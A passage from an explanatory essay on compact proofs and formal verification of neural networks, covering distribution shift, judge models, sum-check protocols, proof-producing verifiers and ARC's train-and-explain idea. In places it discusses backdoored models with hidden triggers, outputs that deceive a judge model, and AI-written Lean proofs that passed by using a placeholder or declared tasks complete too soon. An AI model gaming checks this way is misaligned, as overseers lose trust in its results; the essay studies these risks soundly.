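For long texts, r is usually enormous. Suppose tokens are independent under both distributions, and at each position D′ makes some token 10% more likely than D does. A text of n such tokens is 1.1ⁿ times as likely under D′. With a certified error of 4.7%, the inequality becomes vacuous once r exceeds about 21, which happens at 33 tokens, or at 308 tokens if the difference at each position is only 1%. At 1,000 tokens, r is about 21,000 for the 1% difference and more than 10^41 for the 10% difference.

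Moving from uniformly random sequences to the sensible texts above multiplies probabilities by 5,000 at every position, so a 4.7% bound is useless after one token. If D gives some text a probability of zero, r has no finite value. For example, Wu and Hilton's Spanish template uses only letters and spaces, so no bound proved for it extends to a distribution that includes commas.

The inequality can overstate the danger, since very few texts may reach the largest ratio. But sharper inequalities can't rule out the danger either, because small differences at each position accumulate until the typical texts of one distribution have almost no probability under the other. A network could then fail on nearly everything the user sends while its failure rate under D stayed close to zero.

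### Reweighting the cases

In a proof by cases, each group's guaranteed score holds whatever the user's input distribution is. To get a bound for the user's distribution D′, the checker only has to replace each group's probability pᵢ with its probability under D′.

Suppose a proof has three groups, and the checker has settled the first two:

| Group | Guaranteed score | Probability under D | Probability under D′ |
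|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 1 | 6% | 79% |
| C | 0 | 4% | 1% |

The bound is 96% under D and 99% under D′. The ratio inequality would be much weaker because group B becomes about 13 times as likely. It allows a failure rate of up to 53%, even though the network never fails in group B. If the user instead drew half of all inputs from group C, reweighting would give a bound of at most 50%.

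Gross and colleagues describe changing the input distribution as a small change to their programs, which keep the code that checks a group separate from the code that combines the groups. In the cubic proof, if the user's numbers are independent but not equally likely, the checker can add up the probabilities of the passing numbers instead of counting them. If the numbers depend on each other, this doesn't work, and finding the groups' new weights may take the most computation.

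They also warn that the bound may be poor for a distribution far from uniform, because the proof may devote too little computation to the inputs that now matter most. For example, the sub-cubic proof does not cover sequences whose two largest numbers are close together. Such sequences are rare among random inputs, but they could make up nearly all the inputs of a user who compares close bids in an auction. That user would need a proof with finer cases for close numbers.

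For unknown or adversarial inputs, Gross and colleagues suggest a very broad D that covers whatever distributions might arise. They correctly note that their proofs divide up all 64⁴ sequences, so one can derive a bound for any distribution over them. But this offers little protection from an adversary who can choose any distribution, because the adversary will put all the weight on the group with the lowest guaranteed score. For accuracy, that score is 0 if any group fails the check.

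Gross and colleagues point out that brute force can cover some infinite sets of inputs, provided that the set is compact and the probabilities are computable. The set of infinite sequences of coin tosses is compact, for example. A program that always gives an answer can read only finitely many tosses before answering. Compactness implies that a single limit, say 30 tosses, is enough for every sequence, so checking the 2^30 possible openings covers all of them. This shows only that the computation would end, and a limit of 1,000 tosses would already make it infeasible.

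The set of all finite texts is not compact, but a proof can set a maximum text length. If texts longer than 1,000 tokens have a total probability of 1%, the checker can count them all as failures, which lowers the proven success rate by at most one percentage point.

### A wider distribution and a second model as judge

On AXRP, Filan told Gross that even if somebody could write compact proofs about very large models, it was not obvious what to prove. Gross thought this was a much smaller problem than writing the proofs, since one can always start with how well the model does at its training task of predicting text. Filan replied that he worried about catastrophes on future inputs that are hard to find, and about answers that only look good. He did not see how a bound on the model's performance on the training data would help with either.

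The inequalities above support Filan's point. If the dangerous input is not in the training data, it has probability zero there, and no bound on average performance limits what the model does with it. Gross accepted this for the literal training data and proposed a different theorem, about all token sequences up to some length, each equally likely. Another model reads each output and judges whether it is, for instance, a recipe for a bomb, and the theorem states that the answer is no.

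The uniform distribution includes every possible text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, a single dangerous prompt has a probability of about 10^−4,699. A proof that the judge objects to at most one output in a trillion would still allow about 10^4,687 dangerous prompts. To rule them all out, the theorem would have to hold without exception, and then the probabilities would no longer matter.

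A theorem without exceptions must hold for every input, however strange. Some input sequences contain a bomb recipe followed by a request to repeat it, and a model that obeys would make the theorem false. Wu and Hilton also propose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. They add that this distribution would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident.

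In his talk, Hilton described a middle way for the model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. If testers cannot write a convincing newspaper article from that year, they could fill in the difficult details, such as the president's name, at random. If there are five such details with 100 options each, and only one combination is convincing, the trigger has a probability of 10^−10, far higher than under uniform sampling. A proof would need an error below 10^−10 to rule out the trigger.

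An audience member asked why the chance of catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should reveal anything about an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same weakness, since somebody has to think of plausible situations first, but he was unsure how good that answer was. He also suggested defining a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can quickly produce such an input, but the definition is exact, so a method that works from the model's structure might still handle it.

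#### Judge models as specifications

Using a model as a judge turns a vague word into an exact condition. Wu and Hilton, for example, define "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 ending its reply with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs. Once the judge's weights, instructions and method of choosing tokens are fixed, every output either meets the condition or does not. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) imagines a weaker model that reads each proposed action and uses a lot of computation to determine whether the action would cause large-scale harm. The model and its judge then form one large circuit, and a catastrophe is defined as this circuit outputting 1.

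The proof has to cover that whole circuit. The checker also needs the judge's weights, and if the judge reasons at length before answering, the proof must cover thousands more steps. Wu assumes that the judge is perfectly reliable and says that a full solution would have to justify or remove such assumptions. Without them, the theorem is only about the judge's verdicts, so an output that deceives the judge satisfies it as well as a harmless one does.

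#### Does compactness protect against a weak criterion?

Gross argued that the judge need not be very trustworthy if the proof is compact enough. A short proof would identify the parts of the model that lead the judge to approve its output, and these would hopefully be the parts that matter for real safety. People could then read why the judge approved an output and see whether it is good or merely looks good. He worries more that an answer merely looks good when more optimisation went into it, and he expects a compact proof to show where that optimisation happens.

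This argument has limits, because a compact proof can still rely on a wrong criterion. Suppose the last layer of a model ignores its input and always prints the same sentence, which the judge wrongly classifies as safe. The bound is perfect, and the proof is very short because the checker only has to read that layer and run the judge once. The compactness does help a person who reads the proof, because the trick is obvious.

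The protection therefore depends on somebody understanding the proof. With 10^4,699 possible inputs, a proof with a billion steps for every weight would still be far shorter than running the network on every input, but nobody could read it. Gross acknowledged that a proof might have to be very compact to be useful in this way, and that people might still need help translating it into terms they understand. Filan concluded that a compact proof of even a weak property would be so powerful that he had become more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

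A modest theorem can imply a lot. Gross gave the example of a web browser that provably never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. No attacker can run arbitrary code in that browser, since such code could print. The corresponding theorem for a language model would be that no prompt makes it write a particular harmless phrase. That would rule out any attack that gives full control over the output, but it would be false of most useful models, because they will write the phrase when asked.

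### World models in guaranteed safe AI

A judge that reads only an AI system's text does not see the harm that the text can cause in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and many co-authors, therefore calls for a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, along with a safety specification and a verifier. The proof then shows that the system meets the specification in any world that the model describes correctly.

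A world model could also supply the missing input distribution by describing how people react to the system and what they send it next. But the same difficulty then arises in building the world model, because the proof will not cover any kind of request, or any way an answer can cause harm, that the model omits. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong essay, argues that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well enough for such proofs, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

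Filan objected instead that the 2024 paper is ambiguous about whether the proof concerns the AI system itself or what it produces, such as code. Gross strongly preferred proofs about what the system produces. For a critical system, he would have a general model write a small program and prove the program correct, but keep the model itself out of the system.

Some programs don't require choosing an input distribution. A sorting program should work on every list, and "every list" is an exact set of inputs. Filan objected that critical systems still rely on people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, partly because it is hard to write a program that does what everyone wants. Gross replied that future systems might be able to write and explain such programs. A proof about a program that lands an aircraft would still depend on an accurate mathematical description of the aircraft, the weather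 and the other traffic.

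## The cost of finding a proof and the cost of checking it

The length of a compact proof is the computation needed to check it. Finding the proof is separate work, which can take much less or much more computation than running the network on every input.

Whoever produces the guarantee, usually a developer or a research team, has to find the proof only once. Everyone who wants to confirm the guarantee has to check the proof each time they do so. Suppose finding takes f operations, checking takes c and enumeration takes e. If m people would otherwise each run the enumeration, the proof saves work overall when f + m·c is less than m·e. With a thousand checkers, the proof can save work even if finding it takes more operations than one enumeration. If the developer is the only checker, it saves work only when f + c is less than e.

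### What compact-proof research leaves out

Gross said on AXRP that compact proofs are quick to check but not easy to find. He doesn't count the time researchers spend studying a network, or the computation that trains a crosscoder, toward a proof's length. If a proof contains a complicated string of data, its length includes the work of reading and using the data but not the work of finding it.

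For a crosscoder, the uncounted work is considerable. The finder trains the dictionary, which took less than three hours per run on one graphics processor for the story-writing model with 33 million weights. The finder then runs the model on every text in the dataset and encodes each token's activations as a list of feature strengths. The encoder multiplies 768 activations at each of 17 points by weights for 1,536 features, which takes about 20 million multiplications per token. *Interactions between crosscoder features* leaves the encoding out of the proof because recording it would take too much computation. The checker takes the list as given and only confirms that it describes the input closely enough, which takes around 15,000 multiplications for a token with about 20 active features.

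But someone who has run the model on the whole dataset already knows its exact score, so the proof can save work only for later checkers. Gross said that a version based on sampling could make the encoding take less computation, but the result would no longer be certain.

The networks that find the largest of 20 numbers are a better case, because they have too many possible inputs to enumerate and the proofs didn't require checking every one. Gross first set a limit on the checker's work, such as v³ steps for a vocabulary of v tokens. Then, for each part of the network, he looked for the division into cases that captured the most variation within that limit. Finding the proofs mostly took researchers' time, but Gross and colleagues could reuse each strategy on hundreds of networks.

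### Confirming a multiplication without repeating it

A checker that accepts a tiny chance of error can confirm some calculations with far less work than doing them. The proofs about the largest number all require multiplying out the copying table, which takes about v²d steps for a network of width d. Suppose the finder supplies the finished table T and claims it is the product of two smaller tables, A and B. The checker picks a list r of v random numbers, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with T times r.

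With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, multiplying out the table takes 2.5 trillion multiplications. The check takes about 2.6 billion, nearly all of them for T times r. If any entry of T is wrong, the two results differ unless the random numbers happen to cancel the error. When the checker draws each number from a million possible values, the chance of such a cancellation is at most one in a million. Rūsiņš Freivalds described this check in 1977. It assumes exact arithmetic, and the finder still has to do the full multiplication.

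### The sum-check protocol

The same trade is possible for a sum over every input. Suppose a polynomial g equals 1 on each input that a network gets wrong and 0 on each input it gets right. The sum of g over all inputs is the number of mistakes. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. In this protocol, a prover who has computed the sum convinces a checker of its value, and the checker evaluates g only once.

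Take three inputs x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and a network that errs when z is 1 and at least one of x and y is 1. A suitable polynomial is

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy) · z

The prover has tried all eight inputs and claims that the sum is 3. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends s₁(x) = x + 1, claiming that this is the sum of g over the four settings of y and z, with x left open. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 6.
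2. With x fixed at 5, the prover sends s₂(y) = 5 − 4y, the sum over the two settings of z. The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6, picks y = 7, and computes s₂(7) = −23.
3. The prover sends s₃(z) = −23z. The checker confirms that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = −23, picks z = 10, and computes s₃(10) = −230.
4. The checker evaluates g itself at the chosen point. Since (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230, the checker accepts.

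Cheating is difficult because the polynomial also has values at 5, 7 and 10, which are not possible inputs to the network. Suppose the prover claims 4 mistakes. The true line x + 1 would fail the first test, so the prover must send another, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at x = 0. When the checker picks 5, the false line gives 11 and the true one gives 6, so the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. Unless one of the checker's random picks lands on a meeting point, the last claim will disagree with the checker's own value of g.

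The actual protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime p. If g has n variables and degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p. For the example above and a prime near 10^18, the bound is about 3 in 10^18. The prover must commit to each polynomial before learning the next random value, so the protocol needs a round for every variable.

With 100 variables, the checker would do 100 short rounds and a single evaluation. The prover would have to sum over 2^100 inputs, about 10^30, and no computer can do that.

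### Batch evaluation in a single message

*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives a way to check a long list of evaluations without any back-and-forth between the prover and the checker. The list contains the claimed outputs, on N inputs, of a circuit that only adds and multiplies.

A small example shows the method. The circuit multiplies its two inputs, and the list is (1, 4) and (3, 5). Label the first input 0 and the second 1. The formula 1 + 2x gives the first number of each pair (1 at label 0 and 3 at label 1), and 4 + x gives the second. Running the circuit on the formulas instead of the numbers produces one polynomial:

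R(x) = (1 + 2x)(4 + x) = 4 + 9x + 2x²

The polynomial R contains both answers, since R(0) = 4 and R(1) = 15. The prover sends the coefficients of R. The checker picks a random x, say 10, and computes R(10) = 4 + 90 + 200 = 294. The checker then runs the circuit once at the same point, on 1 + 20 = 21 and 4 + 10 = 14, and gets 21 × 14 = 294. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a match at a random point is strong evidence that all the answers are right.

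In general, suppose the circuit has s gates and computes a polynomial of degree d, and each input consists of n numbers. Running it on N inputs takes about N × s operations. Williams proves that a message of about N × d numbers is enough, and that the checker's work is about

N × max(d, n) + s

up to factors that grow with the logarithms of these quantities. The chance of accepting a wrong answer can be as small as the checker likes.

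So the number of operations is circuit size plus N only when d and n are small. For a circuit with 2 million gates, a billion inputs of 100 numbers each, and a degree of at most 100, the number of operations falls from 2 × 10^15 to about 10^11, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is close to Gross's ideal of P + N, and the method requires no understanding of the circuit.

The method also gives a one-message proof about a sum over all 2^n inputs of n bits. For a circuit with s gates, Williams leaves half of the bits open and builds a larger circuit that sums over the other half. This larger circuit has about 2^(n/2) × s gates and must be evaluated 2^(n/2) times. The checker's work is still only about 2^(n/2) × s, because the number of gates and the number of evaluations add instead of multiplying. For 24 bits, the checker does the equivalent of several thousand runs instead of 16.8 million.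 Extra rounds of messages between the prover and the checker reduce the work further, towards that of the sum-check protocol.

#### Turning a network into a polynomial

Neural networks do not fit this scheme well, because a ReLU is not a polynomial. Suppose the input to each ReLU is a whole number from −128 to 127. A polynomial that reproduces the ReLU must equal 0 at the 129 values from −128 to 0 without being 0 everywhere, so its degree is at least 129. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so after three layers the total is around 129³, or 2.1 million. The checker then needs N × d operations, about as many as N forward passes through a network with a million weights, so it no longer saves any computation. In practice, ReLU inputs also take far more than 256 values, and attention adds exponentials and a division.

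Converting the arithmetic to logic gates doesn't avoid the problem. Williams replaces "x and y" with xy, "x or y" with x + y − xy, and "not x" with 1 − x. Each layer of such gates can double the degree, so the degree for a circuit 40 layers deep can reach 2^40, or about 10^12. Williams keeps the degree low for logical formulas by first rearranging them into a shallow form. But a formula can use each intermediate result only once, and a network uses each activation many times. Writing the network as a formula therefore means repeating the calculation of an activation for every use, which can make the formula enormous.

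The method works much better with squares in place of ReLUs, because ten squaring layers give a degree of only about 1,000. But the arithmetic has to be exact, so the numbers roughly double in length at every layer. Another option is to check the computation one layer at a time. Williams mentions an earlier protocol of this general kind, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which is very fast for the checker but needs many rounds of interaction with the prover.

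#### Who does the enumeration

In all of these protocols, the prover still runs the circuit on every input. In the batch method, the prover may do even more, because determining a polynomial of degree N × d takes about N × d evaluations. When d is 100, this straightforward method takes about 100 times as much work as enumeration. For the network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, no prover could produce the message.

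The cubic proof for that network takes half a billion operations, and nobody has to enumerate the 10^36 sequences. It saves computation by using regularities in the trained weights, while Williams's method uses algebra that holds for every circuit of low degree. The algebraic methods would suit a company that has already tested a model on a billion texts and wants many outsiders to trust the result, though the outsiders would learn only the model's score and not why the model achieves it.

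### A 200-terabyte proof

A large mathematical proof can still be far shorter than a check of every case. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, at least one Pythagorean triple has a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured so that no triple has a single colour.

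There are 2^7,825 colourings, or about 10^2,355. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes. The proof is around a billion times as long as a list of the triples involved, but its size is negligible compared with the number of colourings. The team also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can rebuild the full proof.

The gap between the work of finding and checking this proof is much smaller than in the sum-check protocol. Just reading its 200 terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes more than two days. The checker repeats a long chain of small deductions but doesn't have to search for them.

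### Neural-network verifiers that produce proofs

Verifiers for neural networks can produce proofs of the same kind, so users can check a report that no input breaks a property instead of simply trusting it. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified the verifier Marabou to back such reports with proofs, and they believe it was the first to do so. Marabou is a successor to the program that Katz and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks.

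The proof is a tree. Each split creates one branch where a particular ReLU is on and another where it is off. At the end of every branch, only linear equations and ranges for the variables remain, and the proof lists what to multiply each equation by so that their sum contradicts the ranges. For example, suppose a ReLU's input is b = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1. In the branch where this ReLU is off, b must be at most 0. Rearranging the equation gives −x₁ + x₂ + b = 0, but the left-hand side can't exceed −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so the branch is impossible. The verifier had to find the right multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

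*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one such combination takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the table of equations and to the length of the numbers. Each weight supplies about one entry, so a single check is roughly one pass over the weights. A whole proof is therefore many times the size of the model.

The 2022 team produced proofs for 113 properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Recording the proofs lengthened verification by an average of 5.7%, and checking them took about a third as long as verification. Of more than 1.46 million branch ends, 77 failed the check. A slower but more exact solver then confirmed each of those in under 20 seconds, so the verifier's conclusions were correct despite the flaws in its proofs.

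#### Shortening the proofs

The verifier records many intermediate facts for possible later use, but most turn out to be useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) traces which facts were used to derive each contradiction and deletes the rest. It also deletes facts that were used but aren't necessary. For example, suppose the left-hand side of an equation should equal 0, but the facts imply it is at most −2. If removing one fact raises that bound only to −1, the equation still can't hold, so the fact can be deleted.

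The table gives averages per property, before and after this pruning. A proof step is one combination of equations.

| Benchmark | Steps before | Seconds to verify, before | Seconds to check, before | Steps after | Seconds to check, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 266 | 66 | 52,890 | 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 87 | 14 | 51,284 | 2.6 |
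| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 1,278 | 1,633 | 8,820 | 266 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8,017 | 0.11 |

For the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Even when such a proof is sound, the only reason to check it rather than run the verifier again is that the checker is simpler and therefore easier to trust. After pruning, checking was about six times faster than verifying, although the verifier then took 24% longer.

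For aircraft collision avoidance, an unpruned proof has about 300,000 steps and each network has about 13,000 weights. If each step takes one pass over the weights, checking the proof takes up to 4 billion operations. Without a proof, there are up to 10^90 on-off patterns of the neurons to try.

Memory was the tighter limit. The original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems, while the version that only traces dependencies never did. The dependency-tracing version proved 107 properties, compared with 82 for the original, and reached the five-hour time limit on another 29 problems. Proofs are not guaranteed to stay manageable on harder problems, since short proofs for all of them would imply NP = coNP.

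The computation needed to find a proof also limits these methods to small networks. The digit classifier has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, making it far smaller than the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, which has 138 million weights. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons for this limit: large proofs fill the verifier's memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts because the proof format doesn't support them. The paper proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and separately proving that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do.

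#### Checking the checker

The proof checker can still contain mistakes, but it is small enough to verify. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that directly proving a mature neural-network verifier correct is close to infeasible, and reports that researchers have instead written a proof checker and proved it correct in the same programming language.

*TorchLean* (2026) uses outside solvers to produce certificates about a network. It then checks the data needed for the theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Such connections are still incomplete. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (May 2026) listed using solvers' proofs in its own tool as future work.

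### Building the explanation during training

All of these methods start with a finished network, so somebody has to discover what training produced. ARC proposes instead to build the explanation while the network trains. This is its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an explanation of a network lets us estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does.

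Let T be the training program. It takes random bits, which determine the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns the trained weights. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining program E that takes the same random bits and returns an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator G has the same task as before, but its squared error now has to match sampling's only on average over both the random bits and the questions.

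The idea is that training adds structure to the weights a little at a time, and E can record each piece as it appears. If E takes as long as T, the total compute for training doubles. ARC calls the extra compute needed to make the system safer an alignment tax, and considers a tax of 100% a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. For GPT-3, it would mean roughly another 3 × 10^23 operations. That is far more than a few million test runs need, so it is worthwhile only if we can use the explanation to answer questions that we can't answer from such a sample.

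Access to the training process can expose the backdoors described earlier, which are undetectable to anyone who has only the weights and the training data. If the training program planted a backdoor with a secret key made from its random bits, an explaining program with the same bits could also compute the key. But a dishonest trainer would have to agree to run an honest explaining program.

The conjecture remains unproved, and the evidence comes from simple networks. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC believed that a program could learn the required explanation while the network trains, but it was still working on how to calculate an estimate from that explanation.

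#### Whether the explanation needs checking

ARC gives two reasons for letting the estimator G use the explanation without verifying it. First, a proof of the conjecture for some kind of network would guarantee that E's explanations lead to accurate estimates on average, so nobody would need to verify each one. Second, when a training program has selected weights because they give an unusual average output, E can track the search and include in its explanation a fact that has no short proof.

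An example with random functions shows why a G that verified the explanation would need more time, by a factor of the length of the weights. Suppose the weights are 1,000 bits long, and each of the 2^1,000 settings gives an unrelated random function that outputs 0 or 1 on a million inputs. A typical function outputs 1 on 50% of them, give or take 0.05 percentage points, but the most extreme function differs from 50% by about 1.9 points. If training picks that function and G can't rely on the explanation, G's best estimate is still 50%, so it is off by about 1.9 points. Running the function on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by only half a point.

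The extra factor of 1,000 is just large enough. It raises G's 10,000 runs to ten million, enough to try all million inputs. If there are more than ten million inputs, G can't try them all, but then guessing 50% is off by at most about 0.6 points even for the most extreme function, which is nearly as good as sampling.

An unverified explanation is most useful to the developer who ran both programs. A regulator who receives only the weights and the explanation would have to trust the developer or repeat the training. Certificates from a proof-producing verifier avoid this problem, because a sound checker's result doesn't depend on where the certificates came from.

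### Proof search by AI

AI could make proofs about networks easier to find. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies having to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to scaling the method. Gross also sees proofs as a target for automated interpretability. It is hard to tell how far to trust the labels a language model gives to another model's neurons, but anyone can grade a proof it produces by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound.

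Machine-written proofs about neural networks did appear in 2026, but they concern other kinds of statement. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) asks how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, and the team later had them checked in Lean. One result is that deciding whether the number of 1s is odd takes exactly n heads. The researchers put considerable effort into stating the question precisely, and in early trials the model declared the task complete too soon.

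One step of that work resembles the proofs about the largest number. Each head contributes a fraction with a positive denominator. Multiplying the score by all the denominators keeps its sign and turns it into a polynomial whose terms each involve at most as many positions as there are heads. With a single head, this step made the cubic proof possible. A machine can therefore find arguments of the kind a general proof Q needs. But this argument alone would not give a compact proof for a layer with 12 heads and 64 tokens, because a table for just one group of 12 positions would have 64^12 entries, or about 5 × 10^21.

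*LARK* (2026) uses AI agents to write Lean proofs about the software that runs networks. The proofs show that low-level programs for graphics processors compute what their definitions in the Torch library specify. Human experts fix the mathematical model of the processor in advance, so the agents can't change it to make a proof easier. The theorems would hold regardless of how well the network was trained.

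Proofs that take little effort to produce also need careful auditing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 machine-written proofs that Lean had accepted. The rejected proofs contained a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. *LLM2Cert* instructs the model not to use this placeholder, add axioms or change the theorem's statement. Bounds on a network's accuracy are less vulnerable to such tricks. Once people have proved the general argument Q, an AI system only has to supply a certificate, and a false certificate can't raise the bound above the true accuracy.

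None of these 2026 projects proves a bound on how often a particular trained network is right. AI's successes in pure mathematics are weak evidence that AI could prove one, because the theorems there usually have short statements, while a theorem about a trained network includes millions or billions of weights with no simple description. The crosscoder bounds on full language models are currently vacuous, and nobody knows whether a better search would find useful bounds or whether no short proof of one exists for those models.

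## Whether the saving grows or shrinks with the size of the network

The useful proofs so far are about toy networks, and large language models have millions of times as many weights. Whether a proof still saves compute at that size depends on what it is compared with. The saving over running the model on every possible input grows enormously as inputs get longer, but the saving over running it on a fixed collection of texts can disappear. Nobody has measured a saving on a whole language model when the bound must stay equally tight.

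### Every possible input

If a network becomes 1,000 times larger but its inputs stay the same length, each forward pass takes about 1,000 times as many operations, and so does enumeration. If the proof's length is proportional to the number of weights, it also grows 1,000-fold and the saving stays the same. If the length grows with the square of the number of weights, the saving shrinks by a factor of 1,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000, adding one token to the input more than offsets this, because it multiplies the number of possible inputs by 50,000.

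Larger language models usually accept longer inputs, so this saving tends to grow. But the saving is relative to running the model on every input, which nobody would attempt. With 10^4,699 possible inputs, a proof could be 10^4,000 times shorter than enumeration and still be too long to check.

### A fixed dataset

Running the model on every text in a collection is a more demanding comparison, because a developer can actually do it. Gross said on AXRP that the length of a crosscoder proof is roughly the compute for one forward pass multiplied by the square of the number of features. The square comes from bounding how each pair of features interacts.

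For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training text, enumeration takes 2 × 10^10 forward passes, one per token. With a dictionary of 32,768 features, checking every pair takes about 10^9 passes, roughly a nineteenth as many as enumeration. With a million features, it takes 10^12 passes, fifty times as many as enumeration. The two methods take the same number of passes at about 141,000 features.

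The effect of scale depends on how fast the number of features grows. Suppose larger models keep to 20 tokens per weight. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, so a billion-weight model might have 20 layers of width 2,048, and 32,768 features would be 16 times its width. If the depth stays fixed and the number of features stays at 16 times the width, the number of pairs and the amount of text both grow in proportion to the number of weights. If the number of features instead grows in proportion to the number of weights, the pairs soon outnumber the tokens. In the table, a saving below 1 means that the proof takes longer than enumeration.

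| Weights | Tokens of text | Saving if features grow with width | Saving if features grow with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 19 | 19 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 19 | 1.9 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 19 | 0.19 |

If, as Gross guesses, a useful dictionary would need nearly as many features as there are data points, the result would be worse than in either column. But developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. With 1,000 tokens per weight, the billion-weight model would have a trillion tokens of text, and a dictionary of a million features would break even.

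#### Work that the checker repeats for every token

The count of pairs omits the work that grows with the dataset. To compare the dictionary's final prediction with the correct next token, the checker must compute a score for every item in the vocabulary. With 50,000 items and a width of 2,048, this takes about 100 million multiplications, or about a tenth of a forward pass. Over 20 billion tokens, that adds up to 2 billion passes, twice as many as the pairs require. The saving falls from 19 to about 6.

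The checker can avoid most of this by computing each feature's scores once and storing them. If 20 features are active on a token, it combines 20 stored lists of 50,000 scores, which takes a million multiplications. The saving then recovers to about 18.

The procedure in *Interactions between crosscoder features* compares only the features that are active on each token, so it does not go through every pair in the dictionary. The paper gives no formula for the total work, but we can roughly estimate it for the billion-weight model, which would have about 8,192 neurons in each of its 20 layers. With 20 active features, comparing their contributions at every neuron takes about 3.3 million steps per token, or 0.3% of a forward pass.

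The checker must then work out how the neurons affect the next layer. Multiplying their values by the output weights directly would take a third of the compute of a forward pass, which would limit the saving to a factor of three. To do better, the checker would have to reuse results between similar tokens, which no existing proof does. These counts also leave out the extra work for interactions too strong to treat as errors.

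### The same tightness

For the networks that find the largest number, going from 4 to 20 positions raises the saving of the cubic proof from a factor of 2^22 to 2^119, but lowers the certified accuracy from 95% to 88%. The two savings are therefore not directly comparable, since the proof for 20 positions would not meet a requirement of 95%.

Nobody can make even this comparison for language models, because the crosscoder procedure gives no useful bound on a whole model of any size. The researchers expect tighter bounds to generally require longer proofs.

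They did measure one source of error at different scales. They trained crosscoders on Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. The trade-off between making one feature dominate each neuron and reproducing the activations accurately was much the same at every size, so interactions between features did not become noticeably harder to suppress over a 70-fold range. This is mildly encouraging, although the same error at each neuron can still give a worse bound in a deeper model.

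### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest evidence that the saving can grow with network size comes from estimates, which carry no guarantee for any particular network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at ARC. Wilson Wu also worked on the permutation proofs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

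The researchers choose the weights at random and then fix them. Each input is a list of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate the network's average output over all such inputs, given those particular weights. The new method calculates how the whole distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next, so unlike sampling, it never runs the network on an input.

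#### Means, covariances and cumulants

The simplest useful description of a layer is the mean of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two neurons rise and fall together. Multiplying by a table of weights W changes the list of means μ to exactly Wμ and the table of covariances Σ to exactly WΣWᵀ.

The ReLU step needs an approximation. Each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions with random weights, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If two such inputs have a covariance of 0.1, the method's formula gives their outputs a covariance of 0.025, while the exact value is 0.0258. The error depends mainly on the square of the inputs' covariance, and covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider.

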